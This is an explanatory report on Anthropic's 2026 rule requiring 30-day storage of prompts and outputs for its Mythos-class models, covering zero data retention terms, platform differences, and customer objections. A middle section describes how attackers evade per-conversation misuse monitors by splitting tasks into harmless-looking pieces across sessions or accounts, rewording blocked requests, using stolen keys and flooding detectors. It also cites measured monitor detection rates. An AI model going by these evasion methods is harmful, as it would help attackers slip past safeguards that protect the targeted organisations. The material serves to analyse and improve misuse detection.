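# Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for enterprise customers and what replaced it

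## What changed, and what zero data retention means

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, twice changed the privacy terms of its most capable models in 2026. From 9 June, it required everything businesses sent to those models, and everything the models returned, to be stored for 30 days, even for customers whose agreements had promised no storage. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, Anthropic acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use on those terms. The announcement introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the automated monitoring but lets customers hold the records in their own cloud storage. EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November.

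The usual summary of these events is that Anthropic dropped the rule, as in the headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* gives much the same impression. Anthropic's marketing added to the confusion. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch page for its newest model at the time, described EFS as giving customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)".

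The summary is wrong, though. The 1 September entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* states that the two models launched that day "require 30-day data retention" unless Anthropic expressly authorizes something else. In late November, *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default minimum. In early December, *API and data retention* still included the error message that developers get when they call one of these models from an account with storage switched off. Anthropic softened the rule for eligible customers, who can use EFS or, for a limited time, the older no-storage terms. Everyone else who uses these models stays under the 30-day default. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the change more accurately than the summary does.

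The June policy still applies to enterprises with neither EFS nor a temporary exemption. People on the Free, Pro and Max plans lost nothing in June, because Anthropic already stored their conversations for safety purposes, as its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* is inaccurate on both points when it describes the policy as continuing for "non-enterprise subscribers".

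### Prompts, outputs and the routes to Claude

A prompt is everything a person or program sends to the model, including the question and any instructions, documents, source code or pictures. The output is what the model sends back. People who use the Claude app type their prompts into a chat window. A business that wants Claude inside its own software uses the API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. For example, an insurer's software could send each new claim letter to Claude and file the summary that comes back. In the basic form of Claude's API, the customer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. The model can therefore answer without any stored history, which makes it technically possible to promise to store nothing.

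A business can buy access to Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the route affects whose retention terms apply. Anthropic is the data processor (the party that handles the data on the customer's behalf) for its own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Amazon is the processor for Amazon Bedrock, the other Amazon route. Google Cloud has one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages, and the company that manages each version is its processor. The 30-day rule applies to the model on all of these routes, but on Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform the stored records stay in the cloud company's environment.

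Providers have reasons to store traffic even though the model doesn't need them to. Some features depend on stored data. A chat app has to keep a conversation so the user can continue it the next day, and Anthropic's batch service, which accepts many requests at once and answers them later, keeps its data for 29 days. The law sometimes requires providers to keep a copy. To catch people using its models for fraud or hacking, a provider may also have to compare many requests, which it can't do after deleting them. This was Anthropic's reason for the June rule. Anthropic denies that it also wanted the data to train new models, and states that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

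### What the promise covered before June 2026

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after returning the response, with stated exceptions. Other providers use the term too, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) contains nearly the same promise to eligible API customers. Anthropic now promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest", which means in lasting storage rather than in the working memory a machine uses while answering. Under ZDR, Anthropic's computers have always had to process the text in order to answer, and automated filters check it on the way through.

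In a version of its help article that predates the clause on the new models, Anthropic offered ZDR to "some enterprise API customers", subject to its approval. ZDR covered the API and products that run on a company's own API key, including Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It did not cover Claude for Work (the chat product for teams), the Max subscription or beta products, unless the customer had agreed otherwise with Anthropic. By June 2026, Anthropic also had a separate version for Claude Code on the Enterprise plan, which its *Zero data retention* restricts to "qualified accounts". Anthropic approves each organization separately, so a company that sets up a second organization under the same account has to ask again.

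Even for approved customers, Anthropic kept the results from its safety classifiers, the automated filters that check whether a request or response breaks the company's usage policy. It also kept whatever the law required and reserved the right to store the text of requests and responses where needed to combat misuse.

That last exception is broader than the name "zero data retention" suggests. The older help article gives no time limit for it. Under Anthropic's current developer documentation, the company may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a chat or session, even when the customer has ZDR. A flagged prompt from a ZDR customer can therefore stay with Anthropic about 24 times as long as the 30 days that customers objected to in June. How much this matters to a business depends on how often the filters flag its legitimate work. A firm that tests software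 for security holes would presumably be flagged more often than one whose work doesn't involve security.

A customer can also accidentally use features that ZDR doesn't cover. Some API features have to store data to work, and the API doesn't stop ZDR customers from using most of them. Files uploaded through the Files API remain until the customer deletes them or they expire. The code execution tool, which runs programs that Claude writes, keeps its data for up to 30 days. Other features store very little. For example, when a customer asks for answers in a set format, Anthropic caches the definition of that format for up to 24 hours after its last use, but not the prompt or the answer.

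ZDR is not the only arrangement for sensitive data. Businesses that handle American medical records can use Anthropic's "HIPAA readiness", named after the US health privacy law. It allows Anthropic to store the data, protected by encryption, access controls and audit logs. However, many of the customers who objected in June had built their own rules around having no stored copy.

### The ordinary 30 days

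Anthropic already stored the traffic of business customers who had no zero data retention agreement. According to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic automatically deletes API data within 30 days, unless the customer uses a feature with longer storage, the two sides have agreed otherwise, or Anthropic needs the data longer for legal reasons or to enforce its usage policy. Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years and its classifier scores for up to seven.

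Anthropic stores more data from its chat products. It keeps conversations so that users can return to them, and clears them from its back-end systems within 30 days after a user deletes them. Anthropic keeps Enterprise plan data indefinitely unless the customer sets a retention period, according to its *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*.

One sentence in Anthropic's developer documentation seems to contradict this. It says conversation content is "not retained by default" except with the newest models, which would mean that only those models have 30-day storage. The sentence is probably only about what individual API features store. The same document refers readers elsewhere for Anthropic's standard commercial retention, and the setting that ZDR customers must turn on for the new models is labeled "Standard data retention (30-day retention)".

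The June rule therefore changed very little for ordinary API customers, and Anthropic told them they had nothing to configure. The main difference is that Anthropic keeps traffic to the new models for at least 30 days, whereas it deletes ordinary API traffic within 30 days. The change was much bigger for ZDR customers. Anthropic could already keep text that its filters flagged, but if these customers wanted to use the new models, it would now store all their unflagged text as well.

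### Covered Models, Mythos and Fable

The rule applies to what Anthropic calls Covered Models. Anthropic defines a Covered Model as one whose capabilities, for example in software engineering, scientific reasoning or cybersecurity, are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if someone misuses them. The definition refers to "capability thresholds" without giving any figures, so in practice a model is a Covered Model when Anthropic puts it on the list. By late November 2026 the list had six entries:

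| Designation date | Generally available | Approved partners only |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 31 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

All six are Mythos-class models, which are the Mythos and Fable models from version 5 on. For now, the Covered Models are the same as the Mythos-class models, but Anthropic can add models from other families to the Covered Models.

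Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly around cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic was willing to release Fable widely because of those safeguards, but still applied the storage rule to it, calling this a conservative approach. Access to Mythos has remained limited to a small group. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the users of Mythos 5.1 as vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and life sciences. The dispute over retention has therefore mostly been about Fable, which any business can buy, and the temporary exemption covers only the Fable models.

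Anthropic's other models keep their old terms. Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July 2026, is not on the list, so an approved customer can run it under the original arrangement, now called Legacy ZDR. A bank that could not accept stored copies in the summer of 2026 could still use some versions of Claude, but not the strongest ones.

### Timeline

- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic designates Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as Covered Models, and the 30-day rule takes effect.
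- **12 June:** Anthropic withdraws the Mythos-class models. It restores Fable 5 on 1 July with the rule still in force, as noted by Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*.
- **19 August:** OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for detecting misuse across related interactions while keeping its ZDR commitments.
- **20 August:** Reuters reports that Anthropic plans to let enterprises hold the required records in their own cloud, a report discussed by Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*.
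- **1 September:** Anthropic announces EFS, launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and offers eligible customers the temporary exemption.
- **9 November:** Anthropic designates Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as Covered Models.
- **23 November:** Anthropic opens the public beta of EFS on its own platform, Amazon and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry still to come, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

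## Why some misuse shows only across many requests

Anthropic's real-time classifiers are automated filters that judge a request or response as it happens. When a filter detects a problem, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. This works under ZDR because it needs no stored history. However, the filter can use only the current request. That usually includes the conversation so far, but not yesterday's conversation or one that the same person is running from another account. Anthropic's argument for storing prompts and outputs starts from this limit.

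Filters can be very good at catching harm that is visible in a single conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it works. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless traffic, the classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test and reduced the model's output rate by only 0.6%.

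An attacker can avoid a filter that checks one conversation at a time by making sure that no single conversation looks harmful, for example by splitting a job into innocent-looking pieces. Attackers also send many rewordings of a blocked request, hoping that one gets through. Someone who has stolen a company's access key can hide among the company's own requests. Analyzing many requests together, called cross-request detection, can find some of this misuse. It needs some record of earlier requests, though not necessarily their full text.

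### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and each suspicious request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. Each suspicious request then doubles the odds that the account is an attacker's:

odds after *n* suspicious requests ≈ 2ⁿ ÷ 1,000,000

After one request, the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are about two in a million. If the provider banned every account at that point, it would ban about 500,000 innocent customers for each attacker. After ten requests, the odds are still only about one in a thousand. Twenty linked requests multiply the starting odds by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which brings the probability to about 51%, even if the twentieth request is as mild as the first.

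Suspicious requests come in clusters, but the calculation treats each one as independent evidence. A security tester who asks one question about breaking into a server will probably ask nineteen more that week, all for the same legitimate reason. If the twenty requests together provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, the odds are 32 in a million. A system that ignored this clustering would mostly flag customers who work in security for misuse.

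The example also leaves out the harmless requests. Suppose 1% of an ordinary user's requests look suspicious, compared with 2% of an attacker's. An ordinary user would then be expected to make 20 suspicious requests out of 2,000. If a user makes that many, counting the other 1,980 requests too makes the odds that the user is an attacker about 500 times lower than before any requests were counted.

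Finally, the provider has to know that the twenty requests belong together. If an attacker sends each one from a different account and nothing links the accounts, the probability that any one account is an attacker's is back to two in a million. Even at 51%, about half the flagged accounts would be innocent, so a flag would justify a closer look but not a ban.

### What experiments have found

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same two harmful tasks in three ways. The models produced at least half of what the attacker needed in 18.7% of runs when the whole task came in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each piece went to a new conversation. Splitting the task made little difference with some models. They also tested ways of detecting such attacks. A detector that judged each conversation separately found 44.6% of them, while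 two that combined conversations found 72% and 75%.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case of an attacker with many accounts. Their simulated attack divided difficult hacking exercises among AI agents that each saw only a small part of the job. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds. Their own monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together.

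The improvement was moderate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks, compared with 55% for the ordinary monitor. Both wrongly refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations, which would be about 15,000 conversations a day for a service with a million daily conversations. The new monitor did better when there was less harmless traffic to search, and Brown and colleagues found that its advantage narrows as that traffic grows very large. A major provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

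Split-up attacks are also difficult to stop at the right moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. The better ones were good at telling split-up attacks from harmless work, but all of them were poor at locating the point where the harm began, which a filter must do to block an attack in progress.

### The cases Anthropic cites

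In its June 2026 explanation of the 30-day rule, Anthropic named state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as misuse that its classifiers can detect only across many requests. It was referring to two cases from 2025.

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and reported it that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful. The main targets were technology companies, financial firms, government agencies and chemical manufacturers, according to Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic noticed "suspicious activity" and uncovered the campaign by investigating it. Brown and colleagues write that Anthropic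 pieced the evidence together from separate sessions.

The extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025 affected at least 17 organizations. According to The Japan Times (2025), the victims included government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions, and ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a larger espionage operation. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organizations in fields including education, energy, health care and finance, as well as several government agencies. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not say how it first noticed them. Pogorelec cites this operation as an example of what EFS is meant to detect.

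The same threat report describes attackers using keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. One group used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. A lone activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. The provider therefore has to notice a change in the account's behavior over time.

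These cases show that serious attackers work across many sessions and against many targets, but they are much weaker evidence that ZDR was hiding misuse. The September report describes the fifty-organization operation and the stolen keys without saying whether any of the accounts involved had ZDR. There seems to be no public evidence that the 2025 campaigns involved ZDR customers either. If Anthropic pieced the espionage campaign together from separate sessions, it presumably had records of those sessions.

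None of these cases would have fallen under the 30-day rule, which covers only Mythos-class models. The 2025 campaigns came before those models existed. The attackers in the September report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The only misuse of a Mythos-class model that Anthropic found was one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Anthropic's argument therefore depends on a plausible prediction that these cases can't confirm, which is that attackers will use the more capable models in similar ways and do more damage with them.

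But the lack of known ZDR cases isn't very reassuring, because if ZDR does hide this kind of misuse, Anthropic's reports wouldn't include it.

Stolen keys are probably the best argument for monitoring ZDR customers. Anthropic approves these customers individually, so few of them are likely to be criminals. But a thief who steals a ZDR customer's key is also covered by the customer's privacy terms, and the bank or hospital that owns the key may not know it was stolen. In its September announcement, Anthropic wrote that some of the misuse it had seen involved enterprise customers' credentials, but it gave no number and didn't say whether those customers had ZDR.

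Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a detection rate for its cross-request monitoring. The nearest figure is the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through a mix of automated safeguards and investigations. Readers can't tell from this count how many attackers Anthropic missed, or how many of the 832 it could have caught from single requests.

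### Could a provider keep scores and delete the text?

A less intrusive option would be to score each request, add the score to a running total for the account and delete the text. Anthropic already does something close to this by keeping its safety classifier results even for ZDR customers, but it decided that this was not enough for its most capable models.

A provider could detect a good deal of misuse from scores. The worked example needs only a count of suspicious and harmless requests for each account. Someone who kept rewording a blocked request would quickly build up a high total. If the provider also kept the time and network address of each request, it might notice a stolen key being used at odd hours or from a new place. Scores also reveal much less than the text of requests, so a provider could reasonably keep them for longer.

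But a running total fails when the individual pieces don't look suspicious at all. A login page and a password-reset email are both everyday programming work, yet together they can be most of a phishing kit. If twenty pieces each score zero, the total is also zero. Isak and Dressman make this argument against relying on a single score, since nobody knows in advance which harmless-looking piece will matter. They didn't test a running total, so how much it would miss is unknown.

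Their own detector is a compromise between scores and text. A language model reads the outputs of each session and marks which items on a checklist they contain, such as a form that collects passwords. The detector adds these marks to the account's record and flags the account once the record contains enough parts of a known attack. It needs only the marks from earlier sessions. It found 75% of the attacks, slightly more than the 72% found by a detector that selected the 20 most suspicious messages and read their text. So cross-request detection doesn't always require stored text. However, the checklist only works for attacks that experts have already broken into parts, and the test covered just two kinds of harm and assumed that each attacker used a single account.

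The strongest reason to keep text is that providers often learn what to look for only after the misuse has happened. If Anthropic discovers in August how a group was operating in July, it can search July's stored conversations for the same pattern, which it couldn't do with only the scores from a July classifier that wasn't built to detect it. Tips from outsiders create the same problem. The September threat report describes a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic that Anthropic first identified after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic would have struggled to check such a tip against past activity if it had kept only scores.

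The text of requests also helps to clear innocent customers. When the estimated probability of misuse is 51%, someone has to find out whether the account belongs to an attacker or a security tester, which can't be determined from the probability alone. The provider could ask the customer, but without the text it would have no record to check the answer against.

A detector can work better when it reads selected fragments than when it reads everything. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave one detector the complete log of incoming messages and another only 50 selected fragments. The detector with the complete log lost about half its ability to find attacks when the test moved to ones visible only across sessions. The one with 50 fragments did best. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each of two sets, and used models from a single family. An attacker can also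 flood a small selection. When Isak and Dressman repeated one session's messages 25 times, the share of attacks found by their 20-message detector fell from 59% to 43%. Still, Azarafrooz's result suggests that a provider could detect many attacks while storing far less than the full text. It would mainly lose the ability to go back and search for something new.

### Why 30 days?

Anthropic has not publicly justified choosing 30 days rather than 7 or 90. Its September announcement refers only to "a meaningful period of time", and Help Net Security noted that the announcement makes no case for 30 days specifically. The June explanation doesn't compare different periods either.

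Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, includes a goal from February to work out better principles for data retention. Anthropic warned there that giving every customer zero data retention would "greatly hamper" the detection of misuse, but gave no figures. It finished an internal report on the subject on 29 March. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced a "major project" on retention for certain future models and promised to publish its thinking. If the report compared different retention periods, the comparison is not public.

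The right retention period depends on how fast attackers work. The table below shows the probability that the account is an attacker's. It uses the invented numbers from the worked example and assumes that the provider can count only the suspicious requests still in storage.

| Pace of suspicious requests | 7 days stored | 30 days stored | 90 days stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three a day | 68% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
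| One a day | 0.01% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One every three days | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In this example, keeping data for 30 days works much better than keeping it for 7 against an attacker who sends one suspicious request a day. A week is nearly enough to catch a faster attacker, while a slower one can escape detection even with a 30-day window. The percentages imply far more certainty than real traffic would allow because they assume independence, but the pattern would remain. A provider could also catch some slow attackers by keeping scores for longer than it keeps the text.

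The published cases don't settle how many days of records are needed. Thirty days of storage would have covered all three weeks in which attackers used one stolen key, and 7 days would have covered about a third. But Anthropic may not have needed all three weeks to recognize the misuse. Some of the other break-ins in the September report took only hours, so a week of records would have been more than enough. The experiments don't help much either, because their measures don't translate into days. Brown and colleagues measured how many steps an attacker completed before detection, and Isak and Dressman counted sessions.

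Anthropic may have chosen 30 days partly for convenience. It was already the limit for ordinary API traffic, so Anthropic could bring ZDR customers into an existing system. Convenience would be a sensible reason, but it wouldn't show that detecting misuse takes 30 days.

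## The June 2026 rule and the objections to it

Anthropic announced the 30-day rule on 9 June 2026, in the same statement that launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covers all prompts and outputs of Mythos-class models. It affected companies that had ZDR on Anthropic's own API, in Claude Code on the Enterprise plan, or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

These companies kept ZDR for Anthropic's older models, but they couldn't use the new ones if they did nothing. Lutkus, a lawyer who warned other professionals about the rule that month, wrote that many organizations had set up Fable under ZDR and wrongly assumed that Anthropic stored nothing. This claim seems mistaken because, according to the same article, Anthropic's server rejects all requests for Fable from organizations with ZDR, so an administrator had to turn storage on before anyone could use the model. Lutkus also called the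 change quiet, but it was in the launch announcement, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* covered it in a summary of the launch.

Section F of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* is broader than the announcement. It lets the company retain and review inputs, outputs and "other data regarding Customer's use" of Covered Models, and it overrides any earlier promise of ZDR. "Other data" probably means records such as which account sent a request and when. Administrators must accept Section F before they can turn storage on.

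The research firm Forrester warned companies in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that there was "no opt-out". That was nearly right, but in its June guide, *Data retention*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) invited customers who needed zero data retention for compliance reasons to request an exception. AWS would consider each account and model separately, together with the model's developer. The guide doesn't say whether any customer received an exception.

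Anthropic gave the storage period as 30 days in its help article and "at least 30 days" in its list of Covered Models, while AWS gave it as "up to 30 days". In June, Anthropic automatically deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described this as deletion "in almost all cases". On the forum Hacker News, the commenter pseudosavant, replying to lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, took "almost" to mean that Anthropic could keep data for as long as it wanted. The commenter was right that some data could stay much longer than 30 days, but overstated the point, since Anthropic had named the exceptions.

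### What Anthropic promised in return

Anthropic promised not to use the stored data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. Safety is a broad category, though. Forrester lists the purposes as catching new kinds of attack, abuse spread over many requests and new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and reducing false alarms. The last purpose suggests that Anthropic might use customers' text to adjust its filters, which a promise about "new Claude models" wouldn't rule out.

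Automated systems check all the stored text. Under the June terms, Anthropic's employees could read a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. Even then, only a small group of approved reviewers had access, and their software blocked copying, exporting and downloading. The system logged every time a reviewer opened a conversation, and reviewers couldn't change or suppress the log.

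Anthropic described this logging as one of several new protections it had "instituted", and Lutkus asked whether that meant it hadn't tracked such access before. The announcement doesn't make this clear. A log also helps customers only if they can see it. Anthropic offered eligible organizations optional "access transparency" logs, which presumably show customers when its staff open their data.

Eligible organizations could also encrypt the stored text with customer-managed keys. If the customer revokes the key, the text becomes unreadable. This protects the customer if its relationship with Anthropic breaks down, but until the key is revoked, Anthropic's monitoring systems can still read the text, which they must do to check it. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, a customer can't turn storage off again in a workspace that uses these keys on the direct API.

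Anthropic published a white paper about these controls, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Data Retention and Review*. Forrester says it covers the safeguards and the circumstances in which data stays beyond 30 days. Most of the protections depended on Anthropic keeping its promises, and customers without the optional logs had little way to check whether it did. Forrester makes a similar complaint about Fable's safety filters, which it calls a control that companies depend on but don't operate.

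### How the rule worked on each platform

The platforms differed in how customers turned storage on and in where the records went:

| Route | What a ZDR customer had to do | Where the records sit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Turn on 30-day retention for a workspace | With Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | The same | With Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Choose the data-sharing mode for an account or project | In AWS, with sharing to Anthropic |
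| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Accept a safety addendum and turn on sharing | In Google Cloud, with sharing to Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Create a separate Azure subscription | Anthropic doesn't specify |

#### Anthropic's own API

A developer who calls Fable 5 from an account with ZDR gets an error with the explanation that "your organization or workspace must have data retention enabled". A workspace is a section of a company's account with its own API keys. An administrator can turn on 30-day storage for one workspace and leave the others under ZDR. The default workspace always follows the setting for the whole organization, so companies may have to create another workspace to do this. The new setting applies only to requests sent after the change.

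The setting applies to the whole workspace rather than to one model. While it is on, ZDR does not cover that workspace, apparently including its requests to older models. A company that wanted as little of its data retained as possible therefore needed a separate workspace just for Fable.

Claude Code follows the setting of the workspace it runs in. For companies that used it with ZDR on the Enterprise plan, Anthropic planned a control that would let the account's primary owner change the setting. It also offered to set up a separate test organization for companies that didn't want to change their main one. According to Lutkus, Claude Code's "best" option normally selects Fable but selects Opus in an organization with ZDR.

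#### Amazon Bedrock

AWS made the choice more explicit by giving Bedrock three modes for storing and sharing data. In `none`, AWS stores nothing and shares nothing with the model's maker. In `default`, AWS may store data to detect abuse but doesn't share it with the model's maker. In `provider_data_share`, AWS may store the data and share it with the model's maker. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are available only in `provider_data_share`. At launch, customers had to select this mode by sending a command, because AWS hadn't yet added the setting to its website.

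Choosing this mode didn't expose a customer's other traffic to Anthropic. If a project used both Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, AWS didn't share the Opus data with Anthropic. A company could also set a policy that stopped anyone in the organization from choosing a mode other than `none`.

Accounts differ on where the Bedrock records were stored. Lutkus wrote that every prompt was stored on Anthropic's servers, whichever platform the customer used. But Anthropic said in its June help article that data from Bedrock "stays in your AWS environment". AWS said that prompts and outputs were "shared with Anthropic" and kept for up to 30 days. It also said that Opus 4.8 doesn't require data "to leave AWS's boundary", which implies that Fable 5 does.

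AWS most likely held the stored records, and Anthropic received either a copy or access to them, though the documents don't show which. Anthropic later changed "your AWS environment" to "AWS", which was clearer because customers could have taken the first wording to mean that the records were in their own account. For a bank deciding whether it could use Fable, the location of the records probably mattered less than the sharing, because Anthropic would be able to examine the bank's prompts in either case.

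Where the data is stored can still matter to companies that must keep it in a particular country. If a Bedrock customer lets AWS send requests to whichever region has spare capacity, AWS stores the records in the region that processed the request, which may not be the one the customer sent it from.

When Fable's filters block a request, such as one about hacking, the customer can have Opus 4.8 answer it instead. On Bedrock, that answer follows the rules for Opus, so AWS doesn't share it with Anthropic. Anthropic could therefore presumably see the original request but not the answer.

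#### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Google Cloud customers must accept Google's "Advanced AI Safety Addendum" once for each project. According to Google Cloud's *Claude Fable 5*, they must then turn on sharing with Anthropic separately for each location where they use the model. Accepting the addendum requires a particular permission, so administrators can prevent ordinary employees from doing it.

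Google stores all prompts and responses for up to 30 days in the region the customer selected for the project, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Both Google and Anthropic run automated checks on this data, and authorized Google employees may look at flagged prompts, so using Fable through Google adds a second company whose staff might read them. Customer-managed keys, one of the main protections Anthropic advertised, don't encrypt these monitoring records. Google does offer more visibility than some routes, because its logging tool saves requests and responses in a database table that customers can search, as Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* describes.

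On Microsoft Foundry, Azure's computers process the requests, but Microsoft names Anthropic as the company that runs the model. The retention setting applies to an entire Azure subscription, the unit companies use to organize and pay for Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic told customers with zero data retention (ZDR) to create a second subscription for the new models.

Many programmers would have encountered the rule through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. GitHub (2026) left Fable 5 off by default for businesses. By turning it on, an administrator acknowledged that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. Copilot's other Claude models stayed under zero data retention (ZDR).

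### How the wording changed after June

Anthropic rewrote its help article over the summer and retitled it. The October version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, differs from the June version in several ways that matter to customers:

| | 10 June | October |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read stored conversations | If "flagged for potential serious harm", or if the customer asks in writing | Only through "a controlled access path", for example after an automated flag for "potential harm" |
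| Limits on reviewers' software | Blocks export, copying and downloading | No mention |
| When data stays beyond 30 days | If "part of a safety investigation", or if the law requires it | If "flagged by our automated trust and safety systems", or if the law requires it |
| White paper | Linked | No link |

Anthropic had made the first three changes by 26 July, when the article still linked to the white paper.

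The new wording gives Anthropic more freedom in most respects. The June version listed two situations in which employees could read a conversation. The later version gives only an example, so there could be other situations, and the harm no longer has to be "serious". The sentence about blocked copying may have been removed because Anthropic changed its software or only because someone shortened the paragraph, but either way customers can no longer cite it. The new statement that by default no Anthropic personnel can read the stored text is arguably stronger than before, because it sounds like a technical restriction as well as a rule about what staff may do.

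The change to the deletion terms is probably the most important. An investigation suggests that someone has looked at the case and found a reason to keep the data. A flag is automatic and may be a false alarm, but it lets Anthropic keep the text for up to two years.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how often this happens. It said that Fable's filters pass fewer than 5% of sessions to Opus 4.8, and that they sometimes catch harmless requests. If all those sessions counted as flagged, Anthropic could keep almost 50 of a company's 1,000 daily sessions for two years. The true number could be far lower, because the filters that redirect requests may not be the same ones that flag them for storage.

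Still, the rewrite may not have changed what Anthropic did. Press reports in June already mentioned the two-year limit for flagged content, so the June article may have described the exception too narrowly and the new version may have corrected it. But companies that approved Fable in June based on the first version would have had good reason to reread the terms.

### Trade secrets and Microsoft's restriction

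The best-known objection came a day after the launch. Citing unnamed sources, Warren (2026) reported in The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms. Reuters repeated the report the same day and said the concerns were about customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* called the restriction a temporary ban, which is stronger than Warren's wording.

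At the same time, Microsoft was offering Fable 5 to its own customers through Foundry and GitHub Copilot. The two decisions differ because those customers can decide for themselves whether to accept Anthropic's terms, while a customer whose document a Microsoft employee pastes into Fable hasn't had that choice.

Microsoft also makes AI products that compete with Anthropic's. According to Windows Central, the worry was that flagged text could become accessible during an investigation and so reach a rival. Many software companies could have a similar concern about their source code. A coding agent reads files as it works and sends their contents to the model. Over a few weeks, the stored traffic could amount to "basically your entire codebase", as pseudosavant put it.

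Anthropic answered that it wouldn't train on the data, would use it only for safety and would let very few people see it. If a customer trusts Anthropic, these promises deal fairly well with the fear that Anthropic would deliberately exploit the customer's code. They do less about theft, because they don't restrict what a thief does with the data. Someone who broke into Anthropic's storage could find up to 30 days of a customer's work there, whereas under ZDR they would usually find only the text that Anthropic's filters had flagged. Encryption and access controls reduce this risk.

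### Duties of confidentiality

The rule was a harder problem for customers who weren't free to decide who could see the information. In its later account of feedback from businesses, Anthropic gave privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports as examples of such information. Many of these businesses wanted their own staff, who already had the necessary training and clearance, to do any human review.

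#### Lawyers

In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. Sharing them with an outsider can destroy that protection, but lawyers can usually use outside services, such as document storage, that keep the material confidential. So the 30-day rule didn't automatically bar lawyers from using Fable, and Lutkus doesn't claim that it did. He argues that lawyers have a duty to protect clients' information and, under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.1, to understand the risks of the technology they use. A lawyer who used Fable for privileged work would therefore have to know about the stored copy and decide whether it was protected well enough.

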